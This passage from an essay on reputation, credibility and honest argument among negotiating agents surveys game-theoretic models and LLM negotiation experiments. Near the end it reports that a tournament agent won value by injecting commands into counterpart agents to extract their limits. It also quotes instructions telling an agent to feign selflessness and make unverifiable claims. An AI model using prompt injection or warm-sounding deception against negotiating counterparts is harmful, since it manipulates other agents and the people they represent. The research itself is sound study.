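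In the coffee example, the café starts out trusting the supplier. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The other agent can show it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. According to Sobel, this can justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But his theory also describes situations in which an agent benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built.

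For example, the café's future business is worth 90 to an honest supplier with a discount factor of 0.9. If the café asks for advice about an expensive espresso machine, and misleading it would earn the supplier an extra 100, the supplier gains by misleading the café even if the supplier is certain to be caught. Two years of good advice about coffee are weak evidence of what the supplier will do now, since a patient opportunist would have given the same advice. The café would be wise to get a second opinion before an unusually large purchase.

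An adviser with imperfect information may never have to sacrifice its reputation to profit from lying. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people with inside information about an asset. Their information is noisy, so the public can't easily tell an honest mistake from a lie, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose an honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time, and an opportunist with the same information says the opposite of what it believes in one tip out of ten. The opportunist is right 74% of the time. Over 50 tips, it gets 37 right on average and the honest adviser gets 40, a gap that luck could easily produce.

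#### Sellers that depend on reviews

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a seller who meets each customer only once, but whose later customers can read what earlier ones thought. In each period the seller has one item to sell at a price of 2. The item is worth 3 to the customer if its quality is high, which happens a third of the time, and 1 if its quality is low. Only the seller knows the quality. The seller earns 1 from every sale and can send the customer a message recommending the item.

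If there were only one customer, the seller would recommend every item, so the customer would ignore the recommendation and buy nothing. If the seller could commit to a policy in advance, it would do best by recommending all the good items and half of the bad ones. This is the same strategy as the prosecutor's, so customers would follow the recommendations but gain nothing from them.

With many customers and no power to bind itself, the seller's credibility depends on reviews. After a bad review, customers ignore its recommendations for a while. This keeps the seller honest if the expected loss from recommending a bad item is at least 1, which is what the sale would earn. If reviews are correct with probability *p*, a bad review must therefore cost the seller 1/*p*. But an honest seller also gets a bad review for a good item with probability 1 − *p*, so its average earnings per period are

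(1/3) × (1 − (1 − *p*)/*p*) = (2*p* − 1)/(3*p*).

| Share of reviews that are correct | Honest seller's average earnings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.11 |

Mistaken reviews thus cost the seller money even if it never lies. Customers must sometimes punish it for lies it didn't tell, because it would start to lie if they stopped.

Reviews make honesty possible in this model, but the same penalty doesn't guarantee it. The penalty exactly cancels what the seller gains from recommending a bad item, so an honest seller earns the same on average as one that customers expect to recommend half of the bad items. Customers benefit from honest recommendations but gain nothing if the seller recommends half of the bad items.

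Best and Quigley show that a website can avoid most of the wasted punishment by keeping a seller's full history private and showing customers only whether the seller's rating is good or bad. After a long period, the website tests whether the seller's recommendations fit the quality of its goods, and gives the seller a bad rating for a fixed time if they don't. Customers don't know when the next test is due. Mistakes in individual reviews largely average out over that period, so a seller that behaves as the test requires nearly always passes.

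This helps trade but doesn't necessarily make sellers honest. The final version of *Persuasion for the long run*, published in 2024, shows that coarse ratings can support any pattern of communication that leaves the seller better off than a single encounter would, including the prosecutor's. For example, a test could allow a seller to recommend up to half of its bad goods. Whoever designs the test therefore decides how honest the seller has to be, and a website that takes a commission on every sale has a reason to make the test lenient.

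Some evidence from finance suggests that summary records can change advice. In 2002 an American industry body made brokerages publish how their recommendations were divided between "buy" and other ratings. Best and Quigley cite research which found that "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and that prices responded more strongly to those that remained.

In a related result, *Marginal Reputation* (2024) shows that reputation can support some of these one-sided strategies when lying leaves the sender slightly worse off. Both papers treat a claim as a message that the listener believes or ignores. The sender gives no reasons, so neither model can represent a persuader that chooses reasons to suit its listener.

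### Rules that reward full disclosure

A designer could instead try to make openness the best strategy within a single debate. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson take this approach in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). Each agent privately holds some arguments and decides which to reveal, but it can't invent new ones. Dung's cautious procedure then determines which of the revealed arguments to accept, and each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible.

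To see why an agent might hide a true argument, suppose a car seller has three arguments and two other people have one each.

- x₁ (seller): the car will be cheap to run.
- x₂ (seller): the car will keep its value.
- w (buyer): a magazine found that its gearbox soon fails.
- v (buyer's brother): the magazine must have tested a damaged car.
- z (seller): the manufacturer inspected that car and found no damage.

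Here z attacks v, v attacks w, and w attacks both x₁ and x₂. If the seller reveals everything, the procedure accepts z and rejects v. The magazine's finding, w, then defeats x₁ and x₂, so z is the only one of the seller's arguments that survives. If the seller withholds z, the brother's mistake, v, defeats w, and both x₁ and x₂ survive, so the seller does better by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

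The seller has a reason to hide z because a chain of three attacks leads from z to each of its other arguments. In Dung's cautious procedure, adding an argument can harm another only through a chain with an odd number of attacks. Rahwan and Larson show that full disclosure is every agent's best strategy if no agent holds an argument that attacks another of its own, either directly or through a longer chain with an odd number of attacks.

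This result does little to protect the buyer of a car with a hidden fault. A seller that knows about the fault has an argument against its own claim that the car is a good buy, and the condition rules out such arguments. The rule therefore rewards full disclosure from agents that know nothing that weakens their own case. It also assumes that the seller wants its arguments accepted, whereas a real seller would willingly lose most of them if the buyer still bought the car.

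#### Catching dishonest arguments

Other researchers assume that some agents will be dishonest. Chiaki Sakama's *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012) models debates between two players who may use dishonest arguments to win.

One way to catch such a player is to look for contradictions in what it has said. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, use the party game Mafia to show how this can fail. In their example, only a killer, a detective and a civilian are left, and any two of them can vote out the third. The detective knows who everyone is, but the civilian knows only his own role.

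The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer. The detective reveals his role and accuses the killer, who replies that she is the detective and he is the killer. Her two claims are consistent with each other, so checking for contradictions does not expose her. If the civilian then changes his mind and accuses her, he contradicts himself, and the same check wrongly identifies him as the deceiver.

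Arisaka and colleagues propose that each agent put the facts it knows ahead of anything another agent announces, then compare what a speaker says with what it thinks the speaker believes. An agent that detects deception trusts the speaker less, and this affects which arguments it accepts. The detective can catch the killer this way because he knows her role.

The civilian has the deciding vote, but he has no private facts about the other two, so the method doesn't help him. A buyer who relies on a seller for information is usually in the same position. A seller that leaves out a fault is even harder to catch, because it may never say anything that contradicts what it knows. Arisaka and colleagues also point out that a deceiver who later has to contradict herself can pretend she has changed her mind, as the civilian honestly did.

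### What arguing costs

Repeated dealings also affect whether agents argue at all. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2010), in *Why argue?*, criticise what they call argumentative optimism, the assumption that a failed argument leaves everyone where they started. They separate the costs of arguing, such as time and lost opportunities, from its dangers, by which they mean harmful side effects. They describe five dangers:

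- The argument backfires. If a capable arguer tries hard to prove a claim and fails, listeners may conclude that the claim is false.
- The disagreement grows, as the two sides discover other things they disagree about.
- Someone's feelings get hurt, especially between friends, who expect each other's support.
- The argument draws attention to something awkward. Adam asks Bob for a loan on the grounds that Bob lent him money last year, and Bob remembers that Adam never paid it back.
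- The arguer loses its reputation as a clear thinker or a reliable source.

An agent can compare the costs of arguing with what it hopes to gain. Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish the chance of winning the argument from the chance that winning will get the arguer what it really wants. Suppose the coffee supplier has a 60% chance of convincing the café that a new blend tastes better, and a convinced café has a 50% chance of ordering it. If an order is worth 10, the expected gain from arguing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If each message costs 0.5, the supplier should send at most six.

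If the café is a regular customer whose future orders are worth 90, even a 2% chance of driving it away costs 1.8. The argument is now worth only 1.2, so the supplier should stop after two messages. It might do better to send a free sample. The supplier has less to lose with a stranger, so it can argue for longer.

The same calculation could keep an agent from raising a useful objection. If the café's buying agent notices that the supplier has overestimated next month's demand, it might say nothing to avoid an argument that neither side wants. Two agents that value the relationship may therefore agree readily and make worse decisions. Whether this makes them more cooperative depends on whether cooperation means avoiding conflict or getting good results for their principals.

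Paglieri and Castelfranchi think that artificial agents usually risk less by arguing than people do. In their view, such agents have no feelings to hurt and don't care about staying on good terms, so they should mainly consider a long debate's practical consequences and the resources it would use. Loss of reputation matters only if the system tracks reputations. This view was reasonable for the programs of 2010, but LLM agents learn from human writing and may respond to rudeness much as people do.

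### Experiments with classical agents

Agents that meet repeatedly can use future dealings to bargain. In *Negotiating Using Rewards* (2007), Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues let an agent promise its partner a reward in a later encounter, or ask for one, in return for a concession now. They tested this in a game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Agents that used rewards reached better deals with far fewer messages than agents that used established tactics without rewards.

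This is evidence that expecting to deal with each other again can help agents cooperate. But a promised reward changes what the partner gets from the deal without giving it a new reason to believe anything. Such a promise is closer to an offer than to the seller's praise of the LandMonster, so the experiment tests bargaining over time more than argument.

Karunatillake and colleagues come closer to argument, because their agents dispute who owes what to whom. An agent that fails to do a task may have to explain why, and the agent it has let down can claim compensation. In the thesis example, Ben, the supervisor, could ask why the thesis is late, and Andy, the student, could answer that his project manager has a stronger claim on his time. Ben would then know the reason for the delay, which he would not learn by simply penalizing Andy for lateness.

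Agents could also trade their rights and obligations, so that a claim on Andy's time could pass to whoever needed it most. This made the society more effective and efficient at sharing out tasks. The exchanges involve real reasons, but they concern duties that the organisation already recognises. A buyer and a seller in an open market would first have to agree on what they owe each other. The results also don't show whether dishonest agents would have done well.

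### Experiments with language models

Akata and colleagues, in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), had language models play simple games against each other and against fixed strategies. In each round, both players see the results of any earlier rounds and choose one of two moves, without exchanging arguments.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 kept defecting. It also did poorly in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, because it didn't alternate between the two places. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

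GPT-4 behaved much like a café that drops a supplier for good after one offence. This deters cheating when detection is reliable, but an agent that never forgives will also lose good partners through misunderstandings. Letting a supplier explain a bad month could prevent many of these losses, but it would also give a dishonest supplier a chance to talk its way out of punishment. Games in which players exchange only moves can't show which effect is larger.

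#### A tournament for negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that did talk to each other. The researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The other two were about a tenancy and a job, where both sides can gain by giving way on the issues they care about less.

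Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). After each negotiation, the counterpart rated how it felt about the experience. The table shows predictions calculated from Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions for an agent with a dominance score of 0.

| Predicted outcome | Chair, warmth 0 | Chair, warmth 100 | Several issues, warmth 0 | Several issues, warmth 100 |
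|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 55% | 73% | 57% | 73% |
| Counterpart's rating, all negotiations | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Counterpart's rating, deals only | 5.68 | 5.70 | 5.64 | 5.65 |

Warm agents left a better impression, almost entirely because they reached more deals. The last row shows that, among negotiations that ended in agreement, counterparts rated very warm agents hardly any higher than very cold ones. Cold agents seem to have made a worse impression mainly by leaving their counterparts without a deal, much as Smith and colleagues' persuaders did when their scheduling talks broke down.

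In negotiations over several issues, warm agents also earned more points overall, with a predicted rise from about 1,200 to 1,460. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned slightly less (1,740 points against 1,800), while dominant agents earned slightly more. Dominance didn't clearly affect the chance of reaching a deal. These effects are modest, since warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation between individual negotiations. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

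The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by injecting commands, rather than arguing, to make its counterparts reveal what they would accept. Its counterparts disliked the experience, and their ratings put it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner planned each negotiation at length and protected its plans from such attacks. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, but still ranked in the 97th for its counterparts' ratings.

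MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* also reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. It says the published version of the study covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

The tournament examined single encounters, so nobody could refuse to deal with an agent a second time. It therefore could not directly test the headline's suggestion that ruthless agents lose partners. The closest measure of willingness to deal again is the counterpart's rating, which is at least plausible because the agents' ratings correlated with those that people gave (*r* = 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues say that the effect of warmth could grow or change if agents remembered earlier meetings, and leave this to future research.

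They also compare warmth with the "niceness" that the political scientist Robert Axelrod found in the best strategies in his tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to defect. The comparison is loose because warmth in the MIT tournament is mostly about how an agent talks rather than what it does, and an agent can talk warmly while it misleads.

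One set of instructions, nicknamed "Mr. Nice Guy", scored 95 for warmth. It tells the agent to thank its counterpart constantly and to "act as though you're not thinking of your own gain". When buying a table, the agent may claim to run a group of 21,000 people, mostly students, and offer to find at least ten of them to buy tables by the next day in exchange for a free table. If the agent were going to deal with the seller again, it would have to find the ten buyers or lose the seller's trust, but in the tournament no seller could check the next day whether it had found them.
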